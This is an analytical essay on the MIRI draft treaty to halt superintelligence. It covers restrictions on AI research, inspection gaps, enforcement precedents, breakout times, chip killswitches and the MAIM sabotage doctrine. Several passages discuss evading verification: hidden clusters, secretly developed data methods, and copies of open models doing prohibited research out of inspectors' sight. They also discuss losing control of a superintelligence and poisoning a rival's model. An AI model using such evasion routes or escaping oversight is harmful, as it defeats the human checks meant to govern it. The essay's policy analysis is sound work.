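Older arms control treaties contain rules that protect satellite surveillance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. Ten were promises not to interfere with the other side's national technical means, and seven prohibited concealment. All 17 were in treaties between two states, so the United States and China could copy them directly, but a treaty with many members would have no precedent to follow. Under a ban on concealment, hiding a building from satellites would itself be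 a violation, and inspectors could demand entry without first showing that it contained any chips.

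## Monitoring laboratories and restricting research

Even if inspectors found every cluster, better methods would keep weakening the training limit they enforce. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware, although Scher and colleagues concede that this is controversial and normally a bad idea. Their argument has three steps:

1. AI capability comes from both compute and algorithms.
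2. If a treaty caps only compute, algorithms will keep improving and capability will rise anyway.
3. A lasting halt therefore also has to limit research that raises capability or helps people evade verification.

The first step is widely accepted, though data is a third ingredient. The draft also covers ways of selecting and generating data, because it counts them as training methods. The second step is less certain, because a cap on compute would be enough to hold researchers back if they needed huge experiments to find better algorithms.

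### How much compute discoveries need

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated the total FLOP of the experiments in the original paper and the speed of the hardware. About half would have been possible on eight H100s or fewer, or with no more compute than it took to train the 2019 model GPT-2. Nine used almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be tested without a full training run. The MIRI draft leaves up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, which is looser than the eight-H100 cap Barnett considered.

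By Barnett's count, all the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 1/250 of what the draft allows in a single run without notice. One H100 GPU running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them in about 28 hours.

Published experiments are an imperfect guide because they leave out failed attempts and much of the later work showing that an idea still helped at scale. Barnett's sample also excludes post-training and the secret methods of closed companies. The hardware used for these innovations was growing by a factor of 2.1 a year, and at that rate the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. But researchers used large clusters partly because they had them. Barnett thinks that under a cap they would run smaller experiments, abandon poor ideas sooner and perhaps look for methods suited to small machines.

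*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the largest efficiency gains grew with scale, which is more reason to think a cap on scale would slow research. An idea that helps mainly in large runs is hard to recognise in small ones, so a cap could prevent some discoveries altogether.

This is less reassuring under the MIRI draft than it appears, because Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed those gains for runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the draft permits approved runs almost 80 times larger. Developers would therefore stay well within the range where the big gains appeared. Researchers also discovered the transformer in small experiments, even though its advantage grows with scale. On this evidence, a compute cap would slow algorithmic progress but not stop it.

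Whether a treaty needs research restrictions depends on how long it is meant to last. A pause of two or three years could account for some research progress by setting a lower compute limit from the start. Scher and colleagues envision a treaty lasting decades, long enough for gradual gains to make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. They also worry that someone could find an approach other than deep learning that needs far less compute. Compute limits would do little to stop such an approach, and a research ban would also be hard to enforce because a few people with ordinary computers could pursue it.

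### What the draft restricts

Article VIII covers four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly raise the capability of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the compute it needs;
- methods for training across many sites or evading the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The restrictions cover chip design partly because efficient chips use less power, which makes a cluster easier to hide. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, is exempt if it does not advance general abilities. The terms "significantly" and "dramatically" have no numerical thresholds, so a Research Controls division of the Coalition Technical Body would have to decide most cases. It would sort restricted work into controlled research, which governments must monitor and open to review, and prohibited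 research, which they must prevent. It could also change the boundaries, but the United States or China could veto a change.

Parties may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. The ban is this broad because a company in one country could hire someone in another to operate chips in a third.

For training runs above 10²² FLOP, developers may use only techniques on the technical body's whitelist. American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and approve the run in writing. The whitelist covers a model's architecture, its data, the way chips share the work, and any other method that changes the weights. It does not cover prompting or other methods that leave the weights unchanged. Inspectors would only have to check whether a method was on the list, not judge whether an unfamiliar one was dangerous.

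### How many people inspectors would have to watch

Scher and colleagues think research monitoring is feasible because few people can advance the frontier, probably thousands or tens of thousands. They added up the contributors that six companies listed for major models, which came to 2,708, and raised the figure to about 5,000 to allow for other companies. Their wider estimates show how much depends on whom one counts:

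| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People one laboratory head would trust to develop a frontier model | under 150 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | millions to tens of millions |

Interviewing even the conference group looks manageable. If each inspector did 200 interviews a year, 350 inspectors could see all 70,000 people annually. The count of people to monitor is more doubtful, because it is based on who builds frontier models today with thousands of chips. Many more people could probably run experiments as small as those behind the transformer, and universities train more of them every year.

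### What the checks could miss

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 measures, some of which are not ready for use. The table combines the main ones with those in the MIRI draft:

| Check | How it would work | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | American and Chinese officials question people who did restricted work or now do something close to it | loyal or frightened people who lie |
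| Employment records | inspectors follow where these people work | cover jobs, spare-time projects and people nobody has listed |
| Whistleblower protection | informants and their families get asylum, and contracts cannot silence them | projects with a few loyal staff |
| Resident auditors | American and Chinese auditors work inside high-risk organisations | work done elsewhere |
| Code review by AI | software scans a company's code and reports only possible violations | code kept off the system, or tricks that fool the software |
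| Inspection of medium-sized runs | inspectors compare code and data with the whitelist | runs below 10²² FLOP, and data prepared by a secret method |
| Capability tests | testers look for models that are better than their compute explains | methods that nobody uses in a declared model |

Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, and recommend holding interviews in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety. The MIRI draft makes privacy harder by letting the researcher's home government oversee the interview. An official in the room could protect the researcher from mistreatment, but few people would report a secret government project in front of that official. Lie detectors are unlikely to solve this problem. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists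 have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

Inspecting medium-sized runs is the most concrete check, because the developer has to hand over all the code and data beforehand. But a company that had secretly found a better way to select training text could apply the method elsewhere and submit only the finished dataset, which might look ordinary. Testers might still notice that the resulting model was unusually good for the amount of compute used to train it.

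The law could still deter most researchers, even if inspectors missed some of those who continued. Scher's informal guess is that criminalisation would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. A standard economic model, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI, helps to show what such a cut might achieve. In the model, the rate of improvement is

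Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour, λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability now falls threefold a year, and the ban cuts research labour to 10% of its current level. Leaving β aside, if λ is 1, progress slows to a tenth of its old rate, and a tenfold fall in the compute needed takes 21 years instead of two. If λ is 0.5, because researchers often duplicate each other's work, progress continues at 32% of the old rate and the same fall takes less than seven years. With these illustrative values of λ, a ban that most people obeyed could delay this fall by a few years to a couple of decades.

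### Cases near the boundary

Training consists largely of matrix multiplication, which means multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications instead of 49. A 2% saving like this, which is equally useful in physics, would hardly count as a dramatic reduction. Software that doubled the speed of training on existing chips probably would count, even if it produced identical mathematical results. It would also make the treaty's accounts inaccurate, because 16 chips could then do the work of 32.

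Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, is safety work that a pause should give people time to do. But it could also reveal ways to train models with less compute. A team might discover, for example, that a third of a model's layers contribute almost nothing, so a smaller model would perform just as well. Article VIII does not exempt interpretability research as such. The Research Controls division could classify the project as controlled, let it continue and block publication of the part that saves compute. The draft also provides secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, but the team would have to recognise what it had found before presenting it at a conference.

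An open-source optimiser would be harder to contain. Optimisers determine how far to adjust each weight at every training step. Barnett puts the compute used to develop AdamW, one of the most widely used, at about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 12 hours on one H100. An improved version would help train medical-image classifiers as well as chatbots. Gundlach and colleagues found that a better optimiser gave less than a twofold gain, but about the same gain at every scale they tested. A new optimiser would therefore help a small hidden cluster about as much as a large one. Inspectors could keep it out of approved runs, but not out of small ones once the code was public.

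The draft treaty bans teaching prohibited research, but Article VIII does not specify whether this includes methods published before the treaty. A university course on the transformer, for example, teaches material that anyone can already read. An exercise in which students compete to train a small language model with the least compute is more likely to fall under the ban, which is meant to prevent people from finding ways to train models with less compute. Negotiators could exempt published methods and very small experiments, but any exemption broad enough for classroom use would also permit some real discoveries, because many past discoveries needed little compute.

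### Precedents in physics, cryptography and biology

Scher and colleagues cite restrictions in all three fields as precedents, but some worked better than others. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues in America and France to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway, and German scientists alerted their government within days. American physicists began to censor themselves in 1940 and withheld evidence that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, relying on a faulty measurement, pursued heavy water, which was much scarcer. But in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals, took this as a clue to secret research, and wrote to Stalin. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies.

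The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this "born secret" rule is constitutional. In 1979, the government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Secrecy probably delayed other countries' weapons, but those countries also needed plutonium or enriched uranium, which was harder to get than the ideas.

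Controls on cryptography could not work by restricting a scarce material. The United States treated encryption software as a munition until 1996. Scher and colleagues credit this policy with preventing companies from developing and using encryption more widely. The policy may have slowed commercial use, but it did not stop the ideas from spreading. British government mathematicians had secretly invented public-key encryption by 1973, and American academics independently reinvented and published it within four years. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Supporters later exported the source code as a printed book, which the rules did not cover.

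Biologists had more success with voluntary restraint. In 1974, leading researchers called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists replaced it with safety guidelines and ruled out the most dangerous experiments. The main American funding agency adopted its own rules in 1976 and relaxed them as fears eased. Scientists gave up much less than they would under an AI ban, because the pause lasted only months and most of their work could continue. The voluntary limits also did not bind the Soviet Union, which set up a secret programme in the 1970s to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons.

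AI algorithms are as easy to copy as encryption software, but using them at the frontier still requires scarce chips, much as building a nuclear bomb requires scarce fissile material. Restrictions on AI research should therefore work better than restrictions on cryptography as long as chip controls hold. If better methods made large clusters unnecessary, restrictions on AI research would probably work no better than those on cryptography.

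### Objections to restricting research

A ban would stop scientists from pursuing and publishing a wide range of ideas. Scher and colleagues reply that it would be fairly broad within AI but should do little damage outside it, and that they see no other way to stop superintelligence. American courts might still object on free speech grounds. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected speech, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a final ruling.

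The surveillance would also be unusually personal, since officials from a rival power would question researchers and follow their careers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is more dangerous, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten people, might gain power that nobody could challenge. They propose narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. This reply will persuade people who think superintelligence is likely soon, but to anyone who doubts that, the surveillance would do definite harm and might bring no benefit. The treaty text also needs revision, because Article IX promises to keep researchers' sensitive information as confidential as possible, while Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the US and Chinese governments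 unfiltered.

Researchers might also move to a country outside the treaty. The drafters hope for near-universal membership and would deny chips to non-members, so researchers who moved could run little more than small experiments. The drafters also suggest paying researchers to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, did for former Soviet weapons scientists. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion annually, which a coalition of large states could afford. Payments would be less effective with researchers who thought the ban was wrong.

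Safety research could suffer too, because it often improves capability. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and made chatbots commercially useful. Under the draft, researchers could keep studying existing models, and the technical body could grant exemptions for safety evaluations, but researchers could not study the stronger models that most worry the drafters. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think building such models to help solve alignment would be an irresponsible gamble. The harm to safety research would grow with the length of the pause, particularly if the parties required years of successful alignment research before ending it.

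### When AI systems do the research

Interviews, employment records and asylum are designed for research done by people. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude works under human supervision, and the figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Both companies assessed themselves using their own definitions, so the figures are weak evidence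 of how much research AI can do alone.

Cunningham and colleagues modelled whether such help could make progress accelerate without more human researchers or compute. It would do so if

ε₁ + (ε₂ × ε₃) > 1

where each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The first measures how much existing algorithms help or hinder the search for new ones. The second measures how much more capable models speed up that search, and the third how much better algorithms improve the models. In a rough calibration, the condition holds if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues put the current figure at about 9% and find signs that it is rising.

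A treaty that stopped developers from training stronger models would weaken this feedback, because better algorithms could no longer produce much better AI researchers, but existing models would keep working. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if small enough to run on consumer hardware. But monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. In declared data centres, inspectors could screen what models are working on or allow chips to run only approved models.

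Outside those data centres, inspectors would have much less evidence. Sixteen H100s running DeepSeek's R1 at only 4% of their peak speed could produce about 8,600 tokens a second, enough for about 170 copies working at 50 tokens a second each. R1 is probably not capable enough to do frontier research, but a later open model might be. Fewer people would also know about a project this small. If each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that anyone on a staff of five would do so that year would be only about 5%.

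In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If the companies' newer figures are roughly right, a treaty signed now would also have to stop legal models from doing prohibited research. Governments could order Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict or shut down their systems, but they could not recall open models. If open models stay about six months behind the frontier, then by early 2027 anyone could have a research assistant comparable to the one Anthropic had in August 2026.

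## Responding to violations and withdrawal

Detecting a violation achieves little unless other states act on it, and most of the technical work on AI treaties does not address how they should act. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, do not specify what should follow once inspectors find a violation, or what response would deter one. The MIRI draft sets out a procedure, but it would work much better against a small state than against the two powers that run the agreement.

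### From suspicion to a finding

Suppose satellite images show a large new cooling plant beside a small warehouse, and customs records show more servers entering the region than its declared clusters need. The plant might be cooling a hidden cluster or a frozen food store. The table compares who would decide how to respond under the MIRI draft and under a UN model that copied the IAEA's procedures.

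| Stage | MIRI draft | UN model |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous evidence | any party can raise a concern | agency staff compare their sources and question the state |
| Consultation | the accused state replies within 36 hours and explains within five days | agency and state negotiate, often for months or years |
| Inspection | the Executive Council approves it by consensus, and the host gives access within 24 hours | the agency requests access, and its 35-member board can declare the matter urgent |
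| Finding | the Executive Council decides by consensus | the board decides by majority vote |
| Response | the council can demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions, and any party may act alone | the Security Council needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member |

Scher and colleagues adapted their timetable from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, but cut this to five because AI work moves so quickly. Even so, an accuser that waited for the explanation and then obtained an inspection would need about six days, with no time for debate. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a prohibited run in that time. Once the council has called an inspection, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. But the host must approve the inspectors, and its territory can be inspected in this way at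 most 20 times a year.

The United States and China could together order an inspection if the warehouse were in Brazil. If it were in China, China could vote to block the inspection, the finding and the penalty, and the United States could do the same for a site in Nevada. The draft also lets either country inspect suspected sites on its own initiative, so negotiators would have to settle which rule applies when one of them is the suspect.

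Under a UN model, one body would find violations and the Security Council would penalize them. A board like the IAEA's, where no state has a veto, could find the United States or China in breach. But both are permanent members of the Security Council and could veto any action against themselves, as could Russia, Britain and France. Permanent members can also protect their allies. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which was supplying Russia with weapons.

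The MIRI draft lets parties bypass its vetoes by taking what it calls Protective Actions. Any party with "credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a facility without asking the council first. The party should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, unless there is no time. It must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other parties agree not to retaliate.

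The accuser therefore judges its own evidence. The council reviews each action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block criticism of its own strike. The legal basis is also weaker than it appears in the draft, which relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far it allows a state to strike first. The Charter also takes precedence over other treaties, so the parties could not create a new right to use force by treaty.

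### Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran

Iraq gave up its nuclear programme only after losing the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered it to disarm, and inspectors spent the following years finding and destroying the programme's equipment. Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of December 1998, which followed Iraqi obstruction of inspectors, as a precedent for Protective Actions. The 2003 invasion is a less comfortable precedent. The American and British governments acted without clear Security Council approval, claiming that Iraq still had prohibited weapons programmes, but searchers afterwards found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

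North Korea's case shows how little a withdrawal clause can do to keep a state in a treaty. A party to the NPT may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. On 10 January 2003, it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council that February, but the council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, after the first of the country's six nuclear tests to date.

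Pressure worked in Libya, whose government had bought nuclear weapon designs and centrifuge parts from a smuggling network led by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003, while Libya was holding secret talks with Britain and the United States, Western governments stopped a ship carrying some of the parts. Muammar Gaddafi renounced the nuclear weapons programme that December, and American aircraft began removing the equipment within weeks. Libya got relief from sanctions in return. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own nuclear weapons.

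Iran's case has lasted more than two decades. Dissidents revealed two secret nuclear sites in 2002, and UN sanctions followed in December 2006. In 2015, Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left that deal in 2018 and Iran gradually exceeded the limits. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and UN sanctions returned in September. When the bombing began, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. In November 2025, inspectors still could not verify where it was.

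The strikes damaged buildings and equipment, but afterwards the inspectors knew less about the material that mattered most. Similarly, an attack on a declared data centre might destroy most of its chips but also end the inspections used to track the rest.

The Iranian deal contained a useful way around the Security Council veto. Under its "snapback" rule, a complaint would bring the old sanctions back after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions. An AI treaty could copy this by automatically stopping chip deliveries to an accused state unless the council voted to continue them. But Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions that returned in 2025, so such a rule does not guarantee that strong states will comply.

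### How responses depend on the violator

In the table below, a small state has neither a chip industry nor nuclear weapons. A middle power has a large economy, nuclear weapons or both, but is not a leader in AI.

| Response | Small state | Middle power | United States or China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the supply of chips | effective over several years | effective over several years, if smuggling stays limited | limited against China, which makes its own; against the United States, its allies would have to take part |
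| Economic sanctions | severe harm, but no guarantee of compliance | strong pressure, though perhaps too slow | great harm to the countries imposing them |
| Cyber disruption | delay | delay, with some risk of retaliation | delay, with a high risk of retaliation |
| Military force | feasible unless it has a strong protector | dangerous, especially if it has nuclear weapons | risk of nuclear war |

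Cutting off chips is the least violent response and, against most countries, the most promising. But it would do little about chips already installed. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, chip faults interrupted the run at an annual rate equal to about 6% of the chips used. Even if every such fault destroyed a chip, a violator that couldn't buy replacements would still have nearly three-quarters of its chips after five years. The embargo would keep that stock from growing, and the violator's cluster would gradually fall behind newer hardware elsewhere.

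Sanctions take longer to work than a state would need to finish a prohibited model. Nine years passed between the first UN sanctions on Iran and the 2015 deal, and North Korea has never given up its nuclear program. A state would probably not accept years of isolation just to improve its chatbot industry, but it might if it expected the finished model to make sanctions irrelevant, and it would need to hold out only until the model was ready. China also makes nearly 30% of the world's manufactured goods, so broad sanctions on it would quickly raise prices and close factories in the countries that imposed them.

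A cyberattack can act faster. The Stuxnet worm, reportedly an American and Israeli project, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, even though the plant was not connected to the internet. Iran replaced them and continued. An AI project could recover even more quickly from an attack that only stopped a training run, because developers regularly save checkpoints. Poisoning the model, one of the options in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), might do more lasting damage if the developer did not notice the corrupted data or weights until training had ended.

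Bombing would have to come before training finished, since it would destroy the chips but not necessarily the model, whose weights could have been copied elsewhere. Large data centres are easy targets, and the MIRI draft would make the legal ones easier to hit by moving chips into a limited number of known sites, but a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could fit into a tunnel. Even a successful strike on a nuclear-armed state could lead to a war worse than most of the dangers that the treaty's supporters want to prevent, so it would make sense only to a government convinced that the alternative was extinction.

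### How likely detection has to be

A simple calculation shows how detection and punishment fit together. Suppose a state gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *S* if the others detect and punish it. Compliance is worth zero, and *p* is the probability of detection. The expected value of cheating is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pS*, which is negative only if

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *S*)

With *G* = 10 and *S* = 5, detection has to be more than 67% likely. These numbers, like those in the next table, are only illustrations.

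| Gain from undetected cheating | Detection needed if the penalty is 5 | Detection needed if the penalty is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 17% |
| 50 | 91% | 50% |
| 100 | 95% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 95% |

A state that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals belongs near the bottom of the table. Heavier penalties let a treaty work with a lower detection rate, but other states may be unable to impose a penalty of 50 on the United States or China. They also have to detect a violation before the model makes the violator too strong to punish. If they find the cluster after that, the violator keeps its gain.

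The condition assumes that punishment always follows detection. If it follows only half the time, and the violator otherwise keeps its gain, then a 90% chance of detection deters no better than a 45% chance with certain punishment. With a 90% chance of detection, punishment would have to follow at least 74% of the time to reach the 67% in the first example. Vetoes and disputed evidence make punishment less likely, so they weaken deterrence just as a poor search for hidden chips does.

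*Plan A* estimates that China would have an 80% chance of secretly setting aside a small share of the world's AI chips. If the remaining 20% were the overall probability of detection, the penalty would have to exceed four times the gain to deter cheating.

The expected gain from cheating depends on what a government believes about superintelligence. Suppose it thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling such a system, valued at 100, and a 10% chance of a catastrophe, valued at −1,000. The expected gain is 90 − 100 = −10, so the government would be worse off cheating even if it went undetected. Scher and colleagues regard the incentive to cheat as illusory for this reason. But a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% would expect to gain 89. It might also fear that its rival is already cheating, in which case compliance would no longer be worth zero, as this calculation assumes.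 The treaty therefore has to deter governments that disagree with its drafters about the danger.

### Breakout and withdrawal

A state can also stop complying openly. Breakout time is how long it would then need to produce what the treaty prohibits. For a state with one million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the present world stock, running at 40% of peak speed:

10⁶ × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

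10²⁷ ÷ (3.96 × 10²⁰) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

If the state had given the three months' notice that the NPT requires, it could finish three such runs before its withdrawal took effect. It would exceed the MIRI draft's much lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 42 minutes. Exceeding a limit would not by itself produce superintelligence, and a state that had obeyed a research ban would first need time to bring its researchers and methods up to date. Nobody knows how long that would take, so a cautious rival would have to plan for it to be short.

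The draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, the same as the Outer Space Treaty. During that year, the departing state must move its large clusters and chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, other states may still take Protective Actions against it. Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty with exit terms this strict. A state planning a breakout would lose its chips by following this procedure, so it would more likely expel the inspectors and start training the same day.

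A longer notice period helps only with states that leave in good faith. Other remedies would have to physically slow a sudden exit.

One way to lengthen breakout time is to reduce the number of chips a state has. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three months only if the state had no more than about 325,000 H100-equivalents, and more than a year only if it had no more than about 80,000. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used this approach, cutting the number of installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 with the aim of a breakout time of at least a year. Iran had few civilian uses for the centrifuges it gave up, but a country limited to 80,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of the world's AI chips, would have to shut down most of the AI services its people use.

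Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place may make breakout too fast. They estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the chip factories. They chose the more permissive version to preserve existing uses of AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and political will would be enough.

Another option is to keep essential hardware abroad. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015. For AI, states would put major data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the treaty. The data centres could still serve customers at home over the internet. A host would be hard to find because it would have to be trusted by both Washington and Beijing and strong enough to refuse either in a crisis. The owner could also keep a secret reserve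 of hardware at home.

Chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed would allow a faster response. If several states had to approve each renewal, the others could disable a departing state's chips by not approving the next one. The licence period would have to be short, because a million H100-equivalents could do at most 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP before a weekly licence expired, compared with more than 10²⁷ under a monthly one. The MIRI report also mentions mutual killswitches, with which the United States and China could each permanently shut off the other's clusters.

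Both ideas depend on locks that the owner cannot remove, and current chips offer little assurance that such locks would withstand a government with unlimited access to them. Even perfect locks would create a new danger, because hospitals, banks and armies might all depend on AI by the time such a treaty was in force, and a rival or a hacker with the right keys could stop them at once. In a crisis, each government might want to use its killswitch before the other did. Licences that expire over a few weeks would be less dangerous than an instant switch, but they would give a violator more time to train models.

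### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think states will threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not they sign a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang made the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the reasoning and answer its critics:

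1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps even by neutralising their nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals cannot rely on a promise that it would not do so, and they would also suffer if it lost control of the system.
3. Frontier AI projects are currently easy to sabotage, because they need huge data centres, fragile supply chains and companies whose security is poor.
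4. Rivals will therefore disable a project that appears close to success, and a state that expects this has less reason to start one.

The name MAIM recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, but MAIM threatens to sabotage a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Sabotage could begin with covert interference in training and escalate to destroying data centres. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* includes the energy supply among the possible targets. To reduce the danger, supporters of MAIM want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell a threatening project from an ordinary one.

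Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, while AI improves step by step. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a specific line, intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that such a process might take only days or weeks to produce superintelligence, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. They add that deterrence can work with vague lines. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive.

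That comparison has limits, because everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, while full autonomy in a research laboratory would be visible mainly to the people inside. Outsiders know how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads, for example, only because the company published its own figure. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a similar assumption in proposals to destroy rogue data centres, namely that progress will reach a level others can detect and interrupt before anyone builds a smarter system.

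In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but that a better algorithm may matter more, as when DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come quickly and in many laboratories at once. A government could miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. If each side feared that the other was about to strike, both would feel pressure to strike first. The spying needed to reduce the uncertainty could itself cause a crisis, especially since an agent who can monitor a project can probably steal from it.

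False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 2% chance of being close to a breakthrough in a given year. Its adversary's analysts would detect this 90% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when the rival was not close. About 84% of their alarms would be false, and a government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack ordinary data centres.

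Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but attribute this risk to the race for superintelligence, not to MAIM. They argue that without the doctrine, states would have the same fears and fewer ways to manage them. This is a fair answer about states' fears but a less convincing one about their behaviour, because a government that has publicly promised sabotage may find it harder to wait for better evidence.

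Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter states at all. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. In the earlier formula, the penalty is only the wasted time and money. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 1, sabotage would have to be more than 91% likely to succeed in time to deter the state. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. The violator would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. They hope to delay superintelligence by some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

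The RAND critics also call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. Each government could sincerely believe that the other is the coercive one, so the escalation might be hard to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

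MAIM and the MIRI draft are more alike than they first appear. The draft's Protective Actions are a form of sabotage that the parties have agreed to in advance, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as a route towards enforceable agreements. A treaty would improve on MAIM by replacing a vague red line with a numerical limit and by giving both sides evidence from inspectors instead of spies. If the treaty collapsed, however, the two powers would go back to threatening each other's data centres, and they would know more about where those data centres are.

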